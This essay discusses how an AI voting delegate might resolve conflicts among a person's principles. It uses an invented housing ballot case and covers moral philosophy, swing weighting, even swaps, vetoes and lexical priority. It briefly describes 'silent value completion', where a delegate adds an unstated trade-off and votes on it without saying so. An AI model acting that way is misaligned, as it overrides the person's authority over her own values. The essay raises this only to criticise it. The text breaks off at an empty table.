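# How an AI should decide when a person's own principles conflict on a specific proposal

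## What it means for a person's principles to conflict on a proposal

An AI delegate is an AI system that recommends or casts a vote for one person based on what that person has told it, perhaps in a questionnaire, an hour's conversation or a written paragraph about politics. Most of this information takes the form of principles, which are general statements of what the person wants policy to respect or promote. The vote is on a specific proposal, such as a ballot measure or a shareholder resolution, which the person can accept or reject but cannot rewrite. The person's principles conflict on a proposal when one is a reason to accept it and another is a reason to reject it. Philosophers have long written about such conflicts within one person, mostly as conflicts of duty, and decision analysts have developed numerical methods for resolving them. When an AI delegate votes for the person, there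 is also the question of how much of the conflict it may resolve on its own.

### A housing vote

The following case is invented. A voter has given her AI delegate three principles:

- H: there should be more housing.
- L: localities should decide land use.
- T: no one should force out a sitting tenant.

A state ballot measure would allow six-storey apartment buildings near rail stations, regardless of local zoning. Planners expect it to add 20,000 homes and to displace 300 tenant households, who would receive compensation. H is a reason to vote yes. L is a reason to vote no, because the state would overrule local zoning. T is also a reason to vote no, because 300 households would lose their homes.

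Counting two principles against one is an unreliable way to arrive at a no vote, because it gives every principle the same weight, though the voter never said they were equally important. The result also depends on how she happened to divide up her views. If she had listed lower rents and shorter commutes as separate principles beside H, the same measure would win three to two.

H and T conflict only on some proposals. They would not conflict on a measure to build over station car parks, since nobody lives there. A better-drafted measure might even deliver most of the 20,000 homes without displacing anyone, but it is not on the ballot. So a conflict always involves a particular proposal. Two principles conflict on a proposal when the person knows what it contains and would do, has settled what her principles cover, and still finds that one counts for accepting it and the other for rejecting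 it.

### Conflicts that are only apparent

An apparent clash of values can turn out to be a disagreement about facts, such as building costs. If a careful study finds that nobody would put up six-storey buildings near the stations at current construction costs, the number of new homes is close to zero and H gives no reason to vote yes. Without construction there is no displacement either, so T no longer applies and L alone decides the vote. Many factual disputes don't have this effect. H counts in favour of the measure whether it adds 20,000 homes or 12,000, though perhaps less strongly at the lower figure.

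*Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information conflicts from value conflicts in its classification of the conflicts that large language models run into. In an information conflict, what a model learned in training contradicts what it retrieves. For example, a model trained on data from 2022 learned that Boris Johnson is the British prime minister, but a live news source names Keir Starmer. In a value conflict, two desirable things are opposed, as when a cheaper manufacturing process doubles carbon emissions. An AI delegate that learned an old forecast of 5,000 homes and then finds the new one of 20,000 has an information conflict, which weighing H against L will not settle.

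An AI delegate that misreads a proposal can also see a conflict that does not exist. Suppose a version of the measure let any city opt out by a council vote. A delegate that relied on a newspaper summary and missed that clause would report a conflict between H and L, even though localities would keep the decision. The measure in the example has no such clause, so the risk here is that the delegate assumes an opt-out and misses a real conflict. The delegate can avoid both mistakes by reading the text, without reconsidering the voter's values.

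Conflicts are harder to identify when the principles are vague. The voter may never have considered whether a household that takes the compensation and moves two streets away counts as forced out. If she only meant that nobody should lose their home without being able to afford another one nearby, and the compensation is enough for that, T gives her no reason to vote no. L is also vague, since she may have had parks and corner shops in mind when she wrote it, not the land around a railway line that serves a whole region. Only she can settle what she meant, because neither better forecasts nor a closer reading of the measure would reveal it.

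The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the same two difficulties for anyone who writes rules for the future. He called them "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim" (quoted in Caputo 2026, *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, an essay that compares AI models with judges). Someone who writes down T before she has seen the measure is in much the same position, because she does not know what cases will come up and has not yet decided what she wants in all of them.

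Suppose the forecast is sound, the text contains what the summary reports, and the voter confirms that L covers zoning near stations and T covers compensated households. Her principles then do conflict on the measure. But her confirmation is harder to interpret than the other two checks. When she answers a question about compensated tenants with the measure in front of her, she may be reporting what she always meant, or she may be deciding on the spot that 300 households should give way to 20,000 homes, and an observer can't tell which.

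### Ross on duties that hold unless outweighed

In *The Right and the Good*, the British philosopher Ross (1930) considered someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the appointment. On Kant's view, as Ross reports it, the duty to keep a promise allows no exception for relieving distress. On G. E. Moore's view, the only duty is to produce the most good, so the person should only compare results. Ross thought both theories too simple. The person should of course prevent the accident. But suppose that keeping a promise to A would give A 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would give 1,001 units to B, to whom the person has promised nothing. Hardly anyone thinks the extra unit justifies breaking the promise, although a much bigger difference might. The promise therefore counts for something apart from the results of keeping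 it.

Ross calls this a *prima facie* duty. An act is a *prima facie* duty because it is of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise, and it would be the person's actual duty if it were not also of some other kind that matters morally. Ross apologised for the phrase because it suggests a first impression that may be an illusion, when he meant a real feature of the act. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (Furlan, 2024) reports a proposal to call such principles *pro tanto* ("as far as this goes") instead, because an outweighed consideration remains a reason, arguably with all its original force.

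On this account, a yes vote is *prima facie* right because it adds homes and *prima facie* wrong because it displaces tenants, and both remain true whichever way the voter decides. Ross held that a person who rightly breaks a promise still feels compunction and owes the other party some kind of amends. By the same reasoning, a voter who rightly supports the measure has reason to push for better relocation help afterwards. An AI delegate that recommends a yes should report T as outweighed, because leaving it out would misdescribe her position.

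Ross gives only limited guidance on which duty should win. He considered the duty not to harm people more binding than the duty to benefit them, which suggests that evicting one household counts for more than housing one. But he thought nobody could lay down general rules for how much more. One studies the situation until one reaches a "considered opinion (it is never more)", much as one judges a whole poem without deducing the verdict from its particular beauties and faults. Ross was also writing about duties he took to be self-evident and binding on everybody. The voter's principles are only hers, so the structure of his account applies to her case without its certainty.

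The language of weight has a further problem. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, Henry Richardson points out that Ross denies that there are general rules and then, in the same paragraph, speaks of the "greatest balance" of *prima facie* rightness, as if there were a quantity to measure. Richardson argues that calling one duty stronger than another, in a case like the accident, merely restates the conclusion that it prevails. If he is right, an AI delegate that explains its yes with "H outweighs T here" has restated its decision without giving a reason for it.

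### Richardson on narrowing a principle

In a line that Furlan quotes, Richardson criticizes the "arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding" of intuitive balancing, which weighs two principles against each other. In *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990), he instead proposes rewriting at least one of the principles in more detail, so that the two no longer conflict in the case at hand. The new version stands beside the old principle or replaces it, and it also applies to later cases of the same sort.

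DeMarco and Ford, who are critics of the method, illustrate it in *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006) with a rule from the bioethicist Tom Beauchamp. In the example, Jehovah's Witness parents refuse blood products that their child needs. The general rule is that doctors should respect a parent's refusal. The specified rule adds an exception for refusals that amount to abuse or neglect or that violate a right of the child. Refusing necessary treatment is a kind of neglect, so the exception applies and the conflict is gone.

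Richardson counts a rewritten norm as a specification of the old one only if every act that satisfies the new norm also satisfies the old one. So a rule to follow a patient's written directive does not specify respect for the patient's autonomy, because she may have changed her mind after signing.

The voter could use the method to narrow H to "there should be more housing *where local zoning permits it*." Every home that satisfies the new principle also satisfies the old one. The new principle doesn't support a measure that works by overriding zoning, so she votes no. But she could equally well rewrite the other two principles as "localities should decide land use *except around regional rail stations*" and "no one should force out a sitting tenant *without compensation*," and then she votes yes. A strict reading of Richardson's test would rule out these two rewrites, since a measure that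 displaces compensated tenants satisfies the new T and breaks the old one. However, his own examples add exceptions to prohibitions, presumably because he treats the principles as holding generally rather than in every case. On that looser reading, she could rewrite either H or the other two, and the two choices lead to opposite votes.

DeMarco and Ford argue that she chooses one set over the other by weighing the considerations without showing it. They discuss Richardson's case of a severely malformed newborn whose parents want the hospital to withhold food and water. Richardson narrows the norm against killing so that it protects human beings who have attained self-consciousness, and also those who could attain it and would not be better off dead. DeMarco and Ford find almost no argument for this wording, and they observe that deciding who would be "better off dead" itself requires balancing.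 Someone who later applies the rule also no longer sees what went into it. They would rather balance openly and give reasons, so that it stays clear how the conclusion would change if the benefits were smaller or the burdens heavier.

The housing case gives this objection some force, because the narrowed T does not take into account how many households are displaced. If the forecast rose from 300 displaced households to 3,000, all of them compensated, a voter who had weighed tenants against homes would want to reconsider, but an AI delegate applying the narrowed T would still vote yes.

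Richardson's reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry develops it, is that a rational choice between conflicting considerations doesn't need a common scale or a higher principle to settle it. Following John Rawls, he thinks that people can revise their judgements about cases in light of their principles, and their principles in light of judgements they are sure of, until the whole set is coherent. The considerations end up "not so much compared as transformed". A new wording of a principle is justified by how well it fits with everything else the person believes.

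This works better for some rewrites than for others. Suppose the voter believes in L because neighbours know their own streets and have to live with the results. Building around a station affects people all along the line, so the exception for stations follows from her own reason for holding L. She would also have to accept the exception if the state tried to *forbid* apartment towers that a city wanted beside its station. If she refuses, she tailored the exception to this one vote, and DeMarco and Ford are right about her. The rewrite of T is harder to defend, because nothing else she has said supports the view that compensation makes displacement acceptable, which is the point in dispute.

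Specifying and balancing principles both require a judgement about what matters. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) raises this objection to the approach of Beauchamp and James Childress, arguing that both methods appeal to human goods and evils and so need a theory of the good. When an AI votes on a person's behalf, that theory would have to be the person's own. In Richardson's later work, as Cruft (2023) describes it in *Moral powers and the moral community*, a conflict can leave morality itself indeterminate until the individuals concerned work out a new norm together, which then needs wider social acceptance and finally ratification by the moral community. One voter's private principles are a simpler case, because she has the authority to write an exception into T herself. An AI delegate can at most draft one for her approval. If it added the exception unasked and voted on that basis,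 this would be silent value completion, which means giving a verdict that needs a trade-off the person never stated, without saying so.

### Five possible responses

An AI delegate that meets a real conflict can do one of five things, or several in turn.

1. Specify. It proposes a narrower wording of H, L or T under which the conflict disappears, and votes accordingly.
2. Weigh. It judges how much 20,000 homes matter against the loss of local zoning power and the 300 displaced households. It can do this by overall judgement, as Ross did, or with numbers such as swing weights, which measure how much the person values moving from the worst to the best outcome at stake on one principle.
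3. Apply a priority or a veto. If T ranks first, or if T is a protected value, which the person refuses to trade for other goods whatever the amount, the vote is no. It would still be no if the measure displaced a single household.
4. Report that the principles do not decide. It sets out what counts on each side and hands the vote back. If it has to act alone, it abstains.
5. Ask. It puts a question to the voter, about compensation for instance, which is worth the trouble when her answer could change the vote.

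The third response has a long history in bioethics, where some writers rank their principles in advance and try to satisfy the highest one completely before considering the next. Once chosen, a ranking decides cases efficiently, but the rankings Furlan lists differ. Tristram Engelhardt puts autonomy above beneficence, while Bernard Gert, Charles Culver and K. Danner Clouser put avoiding harm above their other principles.

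The voter has not said how to resolve conflicts between her principles. Her list contains H, L and T, and it fits all five responses equally well. Another voter could submit the same three sentences and mean T as an absolute rule, while the first voter means it as a strong preference that enough new homes could outweigh. The right vote for one may be the wrong vote for the other, and studying the sentences cannot reveal which meaning a voter intends. The order in which she typed them doesn't establish their priority either. She could add a fourth principle, "when these conflict, weigh them", but that would not specify the weights. Adding "Tenants come first" would settle the vote because it supplies a ranking that the original list lacked.

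Beauchamp, defending his own list of principles, accepts that rules are not always available for this work and concludes that people must "take responsibility for the way we bring principles to bear" on cases and policies. He was writing about people deciding for themselves. With an AI delegate, that responsibility can pass to the machine without anyone deciding that it should, because the choice of method often determines the vote on a measure like this one. A veto for T leads to a no vote, while a narrowed T and L lead to a yes vote.

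## Weighing principles with numbers

Ross left the weighing of duties to judgement, and Richardson objected that such judgements are arbitrary. Decision analysts, who help people and organisations choose between options, weigh more explicitly by asking a person how much she values particular changes, recording her answers as numbers and adding up the numbers for each option. *Decisions with multiple objectives* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1993; first published 1976) gives the standard account of this approach, called multi-attribute utility theory. An attribute is a feature used to compare options, such as price or travel time. The voter's attributes are the number of new homes for principle H, who controls zoning for L, and the number of displaced households for T.

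### The additive value function

The formula that analysts use most often is an additive value function. In the version that Smith and Dyer (2021) set out in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, each attribute has a score v, which runs from 0 for the worst outcome under consideration to 1 for the best. Each attribute also has a weight w. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The value of an option with n attributes is

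V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

An option that is worst on everything therefore has a value of 0, and one that is best on everything has a value of 1.

In the housing vote, the two options are at opposite ends of all three scales. Yes scores 1 on H and 0 on L and T, and No scores the reverse. The value of Yes is therefore the weight of H, and the value of No is the weight of L plus the weight of T.

Because the scores are added together, a good result on one principle can make up for a bad result on another. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), which British civil servants use, calls such methods compensatory. It suggests setting an absolute minimum on any criterion where compensation would be wrong, and removing options that fall below it before adding the scores.

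### Swing weighting

The weights have to come from the person, and swing weighting is a common way to get them. An analyst, or an AI delegate acting as one, follows four steps.

1. Fix the worst and the best outcome on each principle.
2. Rank the swings. The voter imagines an option that is worst on everything: no new homes, the state overrules local zoning anyway, and 300 households lose their homes. Ullman, who writes on engineering design, words the question roughly like this: if you could raise just one of these from worst to best, which would it be? Suppose she picks the homes, then the tenants, then local control.
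3. Score the swings. The top swing gets 100 points and she rates the others against it. Suppose she gives T 70 points, because sparing the 300 households would be worth 70 per cent as much to her as gaining the 20,000 homes. She gives L 40.
4. Normalise. Divide each score by the total of 210, so that the weights sum to 1.

| Principle | Worst outcome | Best outcome | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
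| H | no new homes | 20,000 new homes | 100 | 0.48 |
| L | state overrules local zoning | localities keep control | 40 | 0.19 |
| T | 300 households displaced | none displaced | 70 | 0.33 |

"No" wins by 110 points to 100, or 0.52 to 0.48 after normalising. Normalising doesn't change the vote, so the rest of the example uses points.

The swing she cares about most is on the losing side. A voter who gave L 20 points instead of 40 would rank the same three principles in the same order but vote yes.

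### Why a weight needs a range

Suppose the legislature amends the measure to steer construction away from occupied buildings, and the forecast of displaced households falls from 300 to 60. The voter cares about tenants as much as before. If value is linear, meaning each displaced household counts the same, the swing from 60 households to none is worth a fifth of the swing from 300 to none, or 14 points. The total for No is now 40 + 14 = 54 points, and Yes wins with 100.

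A delegate could also keep the old scale, on which 300 displaced households is the worst outcome. The amended measure is then four-fifths of the way from worst to best on T and earns 56 of the 70 points, so Yes wins by 156 to 110. The margin is 46 points on either scale. The Government Analysis Function calls a scale global if its limits are fixed independently of the options, and local if the options set its limits. Either kind works if the weights were set for the same scale as the scores. A delegate who measured T on the new range from 60 to 0 but kept the old weight of 70 would mistakenly vote no, by 110 to 100, on a measure that the voter prefers by 46 points.

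A weight therefore has no meaning without its range. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), another British government guide, gives the example of a family choosing a car. Safety matters a great deal to them, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it hardly distinguishes between them. Parnell and Trainor (2009) observe that many analysts who don't know the mathematics still set weights by importance alone, and *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports the same habit among people who rate importance directly. Bouyssou and Pirlot write in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* that trying to find weights by asking whether one attribute is "more important" than another "makes no sense".

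People do talk this way, and an AI delegate may have nothing else to go on. Suppose the voter has told it only that tenants "matter most". On her own numbers, one household's home counts as much as about 47 new homes (70 points divided by 300 households, against 100 points divided by 20,000 homes). Tenants matter far more to her than new construction in that sense, but the swing on H is still larger than the swing on T for this ballot measure. T would overtake H only if the measure displaced more than about 430 households. If she meant a strict ranking instead, she votes no even at 60 displaced households. The delegate cannot infer her numbers, or which meaning she intended, from the words "matter most". A questionnaire that asks her to rate each principle from 0 to 10 has the same fault, since a 9 for tenants does not correspond to any number of tenants.

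Language models can already turn a paragraph of priorities into weights. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, LISTEN, in which a model reads what a person wants from, say, a flight, along with definitions of the attributes, and proposes a weight for each attribute. The program rescales every attribute to run from 0 to 1 across the available flights, computes the weighted sums and picks the top flight. It then shows the model that flight's actual price, duration and other attributes, and the model revises the weights. Because the model proposes the first weights before seeing any leading flight, it may weight attributes by importance alone, without considering how much the flights differ on them. The revisions let it notice, for example, that the top flight saves $9 but leaves at five in the morning. A delegate facing a single ballot measure has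 no such list of alternatives, so it would need to state the range for each attribute when it asks for weights.

### When adding the scores goes wrong

An additive value function also requires a condition called mutual preferential independence. In words, how much of one principle the person would give up for another must not depend on how the option does on the remaining principles. Smith and Dyer, citing Keeney and Raiffa, report that with three or more attributes an additive function exists if and only if the person's preferences satisfy this condition. (The full theorem adds some technical requirements, two of which come up again below.)

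The condition fails when one principle matters only if another is met. Suppose the voter adds a fourth principle, A: new homes should be within reach of people on low wages. With the 20,000 homes in mind, she gives 50 points to a rule that reserves a third of them for low-income tenants. Suppose also that two other measures are alike on L and T. The first imposes the reservation rule in places where nobody intends to build, and the second adds 8,000 homes but reserves none. The formula gives the first measure 50 points and the second 40, but she would prefer the second because a quota is worth something to her only if there are homes to reserve. An additive formula cannot represent that dependence.

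The usual repair is to redefine the attributes. If the delegate scores the number of low-income homes and the number of other homes instead of H and A, each number has value regardless of the other, and the empty quota scores zero. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of a diner who likes red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so no score for the wine alone makes sense. They report that many authors blame almost all such failures on badly chosen attributes, but they insist that cases where independence is the wrong assumption are easy to find. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* points out that, in conversation, an answer that begins "it depends on" is a likely sign of trouble.

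The three original principles may also interact. Suppose the voter supports local control partly because she expects councils to protect tenants. She gave L 40 points while imagining an option that displaces 300 households, and some of those points reflected a hope that a council would step in. If those households are already safe, local control might be worth only 20 points to her. L and T together would then come to 90 points instead of 110, and Yes would win by 100 to 90. The delegate can test for this by asking how many points she would give to improving L and T at the same time.

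Smith and Dyer show that scoring improvements directly also requires difference independence, which means that the size of an improvement on one attribute does not depend on the levels of the others. In their example, a person values a life by multiplying its quality by the square root of its length and by a term for consumption. Her preferences satisfy preferential independence, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, but they violate difference independence, because better health is worth more to someone who has longer to enjoy it. If an analyst asked her which quality of life lies halfway between 0.2 and 1.0, she would naturally answer 0.6, but the correct midpoint for the additive formula is about 0.45. An analyst who records 0.6 and adds the scores can rank her options wrongly.

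The two present their argument as a dialogue, in which Dyer argues that analysts constantly make this assumption without mentioning it. Checking it means asking whether the trade-off between two attributes depends on the other attributes, and whether the value of an improvement on one attribute depends on the others.

Hard limits are another common reason for a bad fit. For each of their tasks, Jovine and colleagues had an experienced person write down her priorities and rank her favourite items. They generated 10,000 random sets of weights and checked how often the top-scoring item was on her list. For a student buying headphones with a strict budget and several required features, the figure was 5.5 per cent. The student's list covered 15 of the 77 headphones, so picking a pair at random would have done better. When Jovine and colleagues dropped the strict requirements, the figure rose to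 24.4 per cent, and the weights the language model proposed also led to better choices. The evidence is thin because each task had only one decision-maker, and a low figure means that few weightings pick one of the person's favourites, not that none do. Still, it makes sense that strict requirements would lower the figure, because a budget of $100 rules out a $101 pair entirely, while a weighted sum only takes off a little more for the extra dollar.

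### Break-even points and sensitivity analysis

The voter's 70 points for T and the forecast of 300 households are both estimates. Sensitivity analysis means changing such figures to see whether the recommendation changes. The simplest kind is to find the break-even point, where the two options tie.

Each displaced household counts for 70/300 of a point, or about 0.23. Yes has 100 points and No has 40 from L, so the two tie when T is worth 60, which happens at about 257 households. Above that number, the voter prefers no. The break-even point is useful because she can consider it without thinking about points. A delegate can tell her that its recommendation depends on whether the measure displaces more than about 257 households, and that planners expect 300. If their forecasts are often off by a quarter, the actual number could fall below 257, so her choice is close.

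The same arithmetic gives the number of new homes required for her to support a measure. At her weights, keeping local control is worth 8,000 homes and sparing one household from displacement is worth about 47, so the threshold is 8,000 homes plus about 47 for every displaced household. The original measure is forecast to add 20,000 homes, short of its threshold of 22,000. The amended measure's threshold is only 10,800, so its forecast could fall by almost half and her weights would still favor Yes.

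The delegate should treat her weights the same way. On the original measure, the options tie if T drops from 70 points to 60, if L drops from 40 to 30, or if H rises from 100 to 110. Few people could say with confidence that 70 describes them better than 60, so a delegate that reported the no as a clear result would mislead her. The yes on the amended measure is much less sensitive to her weights. To reverse it, the T swing would have to be worth more than 60 points instead of 14, or L more than 86 instead of 40.

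The delegate should also check whether the scores are linear. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* recommends straight-line scores for light-touch work and reserves curves for the full method. But suppose the voter says that going from no displaced households to 100 is as bad as going from 100 to 300. The first 100 households then lower the score by 35 points, and the next 200 lower it by another 35. If the delegate draws a straight line within each of these two ranges, the break-even point falls to about 243 households, but the amended measure still wins by 100 to 61.

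A small change in weights can change a ranking, as the guide's worked example shows. It scores four options on four criteria, weighted at 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent, and option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5. When the analysts change the weights to 20, 60, 10 and 10 per cent, C wins by 83 to 82.5. The guide advises going back to the people involved to discuss which trade-off they care about most, and possibly keeping both options. A voter can't keep both options, but her delegate can still discuss the trade-off with her.

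### Even swaps

Some people find it easier to judge concrete exchanges than to assign points. In *Even swaps*, Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa (1998) offered business readers a method without explicit weights. The decision-maker changes an option on one attribute and judges what change on another would exactly compensate. She considers the altered option as good as the original, so it can replace the original. She chooses swaps that make all the options equal on one attribute after another, dropping each attribute once they are equal on it. She stops when one option is at least as good as its rivals on every remaining attribute.

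Bouyssou and Pirlot work through an example in which a consultant compares five offices on commuting time, the share of his clients who live nearby, services, floor space and monthly rent. He drops one office because it is worse than another on almost everything and better on nothing. He drops a second because it beats a rival only by $50 in rent and loses badly elsewhere. Of the remaining three, b and d have 25-minute commutes and c has a 20-minute commute. He decides that having 78 per cent of his clients near c instead of 70 per cent would make up for five extra minutes of commuting. He changes both figures for c, which makes the three commutes equal, so he can ignore them. He then adjusts for services by adding $250 to c's monthly rent to bring it up to the middle level and taking $100 off d's to bring it down to that level. Office c is now worse than b on both clients and rent, so he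 drops it. Finally, he judges that 250 more square feet at b would be worth $250 a month. With that adjustment b and d are the same size, but d has more clients nearby and a lower rent, so he chooses d.

The voter can do the same with the housing measure, measuring in homes. She starts with the yes option and asks how many of the 20,000 homes she would give up so that no household had to move. If her answers match her earlier points, she says 14,000. This gives an equivalent option with 6,000 homes, state control of zoning and no displacement. Next she takes the no option and asks how many homes would make up for losing local control, and she says 8,000. Both altered options now have state control and no displacement, but the one derived from No has 2,000 more homes, so she votes no. This difference equals the 10-point margin from before.

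Each question is about something she can picture, and the ranges are built into it, so the delegate cannot make the mistake of asking about importance in the abstract. But a swap requires her to name the exact number at which she stops caring which option she gets, and Bouyssou and Pirlot note that people are less sure of such judgements than of plain preferences. They also point out that the method yields a recommendation without a reusable model of what the person wants. If a new office comes on the market, she has to answer a new round of questions. That is manageable for someone with one housing measure to vote on, but a shareholder whose delegate votes on several hundred resolutions a year would soon stop answering.

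Even swaps also depend on independence, because dropping an attribute once the options are equal on it is safe only if the shared level doesn't affect the remaining trade-offs. People still have to make hard choices about the values they set and the trades they make, according to the summary of *Even swaps*.

### Can principles share a scale?

One objection to both weights and swaps is that principles are not quantities. L is a claim about who has the right to decide, and such a right does not obviously come in amounts. T refers to *no one*, which sounds like a rule about how to treat people, not a wish for a low total. Scoring both in the same points as new homes seems to treat them as different amounts of the same thing. Richardson, who thinks people can choose rationally without a common scale, would see no need for the points. Some economists doubt that the points mean anything. Smith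 and Dyer report that Mark Machina, asked to compare the strength of two preferences, would "respond to this question by asking what it meant".

Decision analysts reply that any choice implies a trade-off. If the voter says no, she gives up 20,000 homes to keep local control and let 300 households stay where they are; if she says yes, she makes the opposite trade. She is weighing these things even if nobody writes it down, and Keeney observed in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* that people usually do this informally. The analysts don't claim that a home and a tenancy have anything in common, and a description of Keeney and Raiffa's book refers to "vexing trade-offs between incommensurable objectives". The points describe which trades this voter would accept and don't measure how much good each thing contains.

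Smith and Dyer also try to answer Machina. They imagine a doctor comparing job offers who would be equally happy with $100,000 in Los Angeles or $120,000 in Ann Arbor if the two posts were equally prestigious. She has valued the difference between the cities at $20,000 without using the phrase "strength of preference". However, the method stays simple only if that $20,000 is the same at every salary. Smith and Dyer conclude that this requirement brings back the assumptions about differences that the method was supposed to avoid.

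The reply succeeds against someone who thinks she can vote without giving anything up, but it proves less about weights than it seems to. A no vote implies only that L and T together count for at least as much as H on this measure. That is true of the voter who gives H, L and T 100, 40 and 70 points, but also of someone who gives them 100, 5 and 500. The same vote could also come from someone who refuses on principle to displace tenants and did no weighing.

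Deriving numbers from inequalities takes many choices, and those choices must be consistent with one another. Bouyssou and Pirlot list the conditions for the additive model. The person's preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two options, she prefers one or is exactly indifferent. They must also be transitive, so that if she prefers the first option to the second and the second to the third, she prefers the first to the third.

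Completeness is the requirement that real voters seem least likely to meet. The voter may be unable to say whether 14,000 homes would make up for displacing 300 households. If she is indifferent, 14,100 homes should settle the matter in favour of building. If she still can't say at 14,100, she was not indifferent, and 14,000 was not her exchange rate. She would give a figure if a delegate pressed her for one, but she might do so only to end the conversation.

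*Decision Analysis for Practitioners* suggests a more modest way to understand the numbers. The classical theory derives the formula from axioms of rational preference. Because real decision-makers are not necessarily rational, *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* starts from the formula instead and argues that anyone who adopts it will satisfy the axioms for as long as she follows it. On this view, the voter's weights need not have existed before she was questioned. She can adopt them, look at what they imply for several measures and change them if she dislikes the result. Only if she adopts the weights herself does this answer much of the common-scale objection, because then nobody has to claim to have discovered how many homes a tenancy is worth.

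Every vote implies a trade-off, which is a good reason for an AI delegate to state the trade-off openly, but doesn't give it the authority to choose one for a voter who never supplied weights. The delegate also has more options than the reply suggests, because it can abstain or return the question to the voter without committing them to a rate of exchange between homes and tenancies.

Bouyssou and Pirlot's list also includes the Archimedean condition, named after the property of ordinary numbers that any positive amount, however small, will exceed any other number if added to itself enough times. Applied to the vote, it means that enough additional homes must outweigh the displacement of 300 households. A voter who denies this can be consistent, but no set of weights can represent her preferences. Raising T to 10,000 points would not solve the problem, since a measure that added slightly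 more than two million homes would still win.

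## Principles that a person will not trade

If the voter says that no number of new homes would justify forcing out a sitting tenant, T is a protected value for her, and the weights described above cannot represent it. Four other rules can represent it: strict priority, a veto, a veto above a threshold, and a side constraint on what she may help bring about. With a threshold of 100 households, all four lead her to vote no on the original measure, which displaces 300, but they lead to different votes on variants of that measure.

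### Strict priority

Strict priority is also called lexical priority because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* defines one moral requirement as lexically prior to another if people must uphold it no matter how many violations of the other result from doing so. The term comes from John Rawls, whose final statement of his principles of justice ranks them in lexical order, with equal basic liberties first (reproduced in Pomona College's *Rawls's Principles of Justice*, 2015).

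To apply the rule to T and H, a delegate can write each option as a pair of numbers, first the number of displaced households as a negative, then the number of new homes. Option (t₁, h₁) beats option (t₂, h₂) if t₁ is greater than t₂, or if t₁ equals t₂ and h₁ is greater than h₂. Yes is (−300, 20,000) and No is (0, 0), so No wins on the first number and the new homes don't affect the result. No would still win if Yes displaced 60 households, or only one.

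Under strict priority, lower principles affect the choice only when the options tie exactly on the top one. Suppose a voter must choose between two measures. One displaces 41 households and adds 20,000 homes, and the other displaces 40 and adds 50. Strict priority for tenants selects the second measure, which a voter who typed "tenants come first" may not have intended.

### Vetoes and thresholds

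A veto removes any option that breaches the protected principle, whatever its other merits. The person then uses their other principles to choose among the remaining options. Under a strict veto on displacement, the voter rejects the measure whether it displaces 300 households or one.

A threshold makes the veto less strict. If the limit is 100 households, she still rejects the original measure. The amended one displaces only 60, so the veto doesn't apply, and weighing her principles gives a yes.

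The French operations researcher Bernard Roy built vetoes of this kind into his ELECTRE methods, which compare options in pairs. Roy, in *The Outranking Approach and the Foundations of ELECTRE Methods*, calls the basic relation outranking: one option outranks another if there is a good enough case that it is at least as good. In the simplest version, x outranks y if it passes two tests:

- Concordance: the principles on which x does at least as well as y have coefficients that add up to at least a set level s.
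- No veto: there is no principle on which y beats x by as much as that principle's veto threshold v.

Each principle's coefficient works like a vote that counts in full for the option that does better on that principle, whether the difference is one home or 20,000. Rating principles by importance therefore suits this method better than it suits swing weights, where it makes no sense.

Suppose the coefficients are 0.6 for H, 0.15 for L and 0.25 for T, the required level is 0.6, and the veto threshold on T is 100 households. On the original measure, Yes passes the concordance test with 0.6, but No beats it by 300 households on T, which exceeds the veto threshold, so Yes does not outrank No. No fails the concordance test with only 0.4, so it does not outrank Yes either, and Roy's methods treat the two as incomparable. On the amended measure, the gap on T is only 60 households, so the veto no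 longer applies and Yes outranks No.

In ELECTRE, then, a veto defeats the case for yes but does not support a no. A delegate needs a further rule to reach a definite no, perhaps that the status quo wins when the options are incomparable, and the voter would have to agree to that rule. Roy's threshold also applies to the gap between two options, not to either option's total. If rising rents would displace 250 households without the measure, the gap is only 50, so there is no veto even though both options exceed a cap of 100.

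The voter never gave the number 100. The words "no one" in her principle suggest a threshold of zero. With any higher threshold, a small difference in displacement can reverse her decision. If it were 100, she would accept a measure that displaces 99 households for a modest number of homes but reject one that displaces 101, however many homes it added. Dias and Mousseau (2006) work on inferring veto parameters from a person's judgements about examples, without asking for the number directly. If the voter would accept a measure that displaces 80 households but reject one that displaces 150, her threshold lies somewhere in between, which is precise enough for both versions of the housing measure.

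However, she might have no veto and reject the measure that displaces 150 households because she weighs tenants heavily. The delegate can check by raising the number of homes in the example. At the weights she gave earlier, 15,000 homes would make up for 150 displaced households and the loss of local control. If she still refuses at 200,000 homes, those weights do not describe how she decides, and a veto is the more likely explanation.

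### Side constraints

A side constraint limits what a person may do but does not give her a goal to promote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains that people who accept a constraint against killing hold that one should not kill even to prevent several other killings. The voter's constraint might be "I will not help force anyone out of their home."

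Suppose planners also forecast that if the measure fails, rents near the stations will rise and 500 households will lose their tenancies. If T is a goal with strict priority, the voter should now vote yes, since 300 is fewer than 500. If T is a side constraint, she should still vote no, because she would share responsibility for the 300 evictions, while landlords would be responsible for the 500.

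The table shows her vote under each rule. Where a rule leaves the choice to the other principles, the table uses the points from the swing-weighting example. The last column assumes that a household driven out by rising rents counts as forced out.

| Rule for T | Yes displaces 300 | Yes displaces 60 | Yes displaces 1 | Yes displaces 300, No displaces 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
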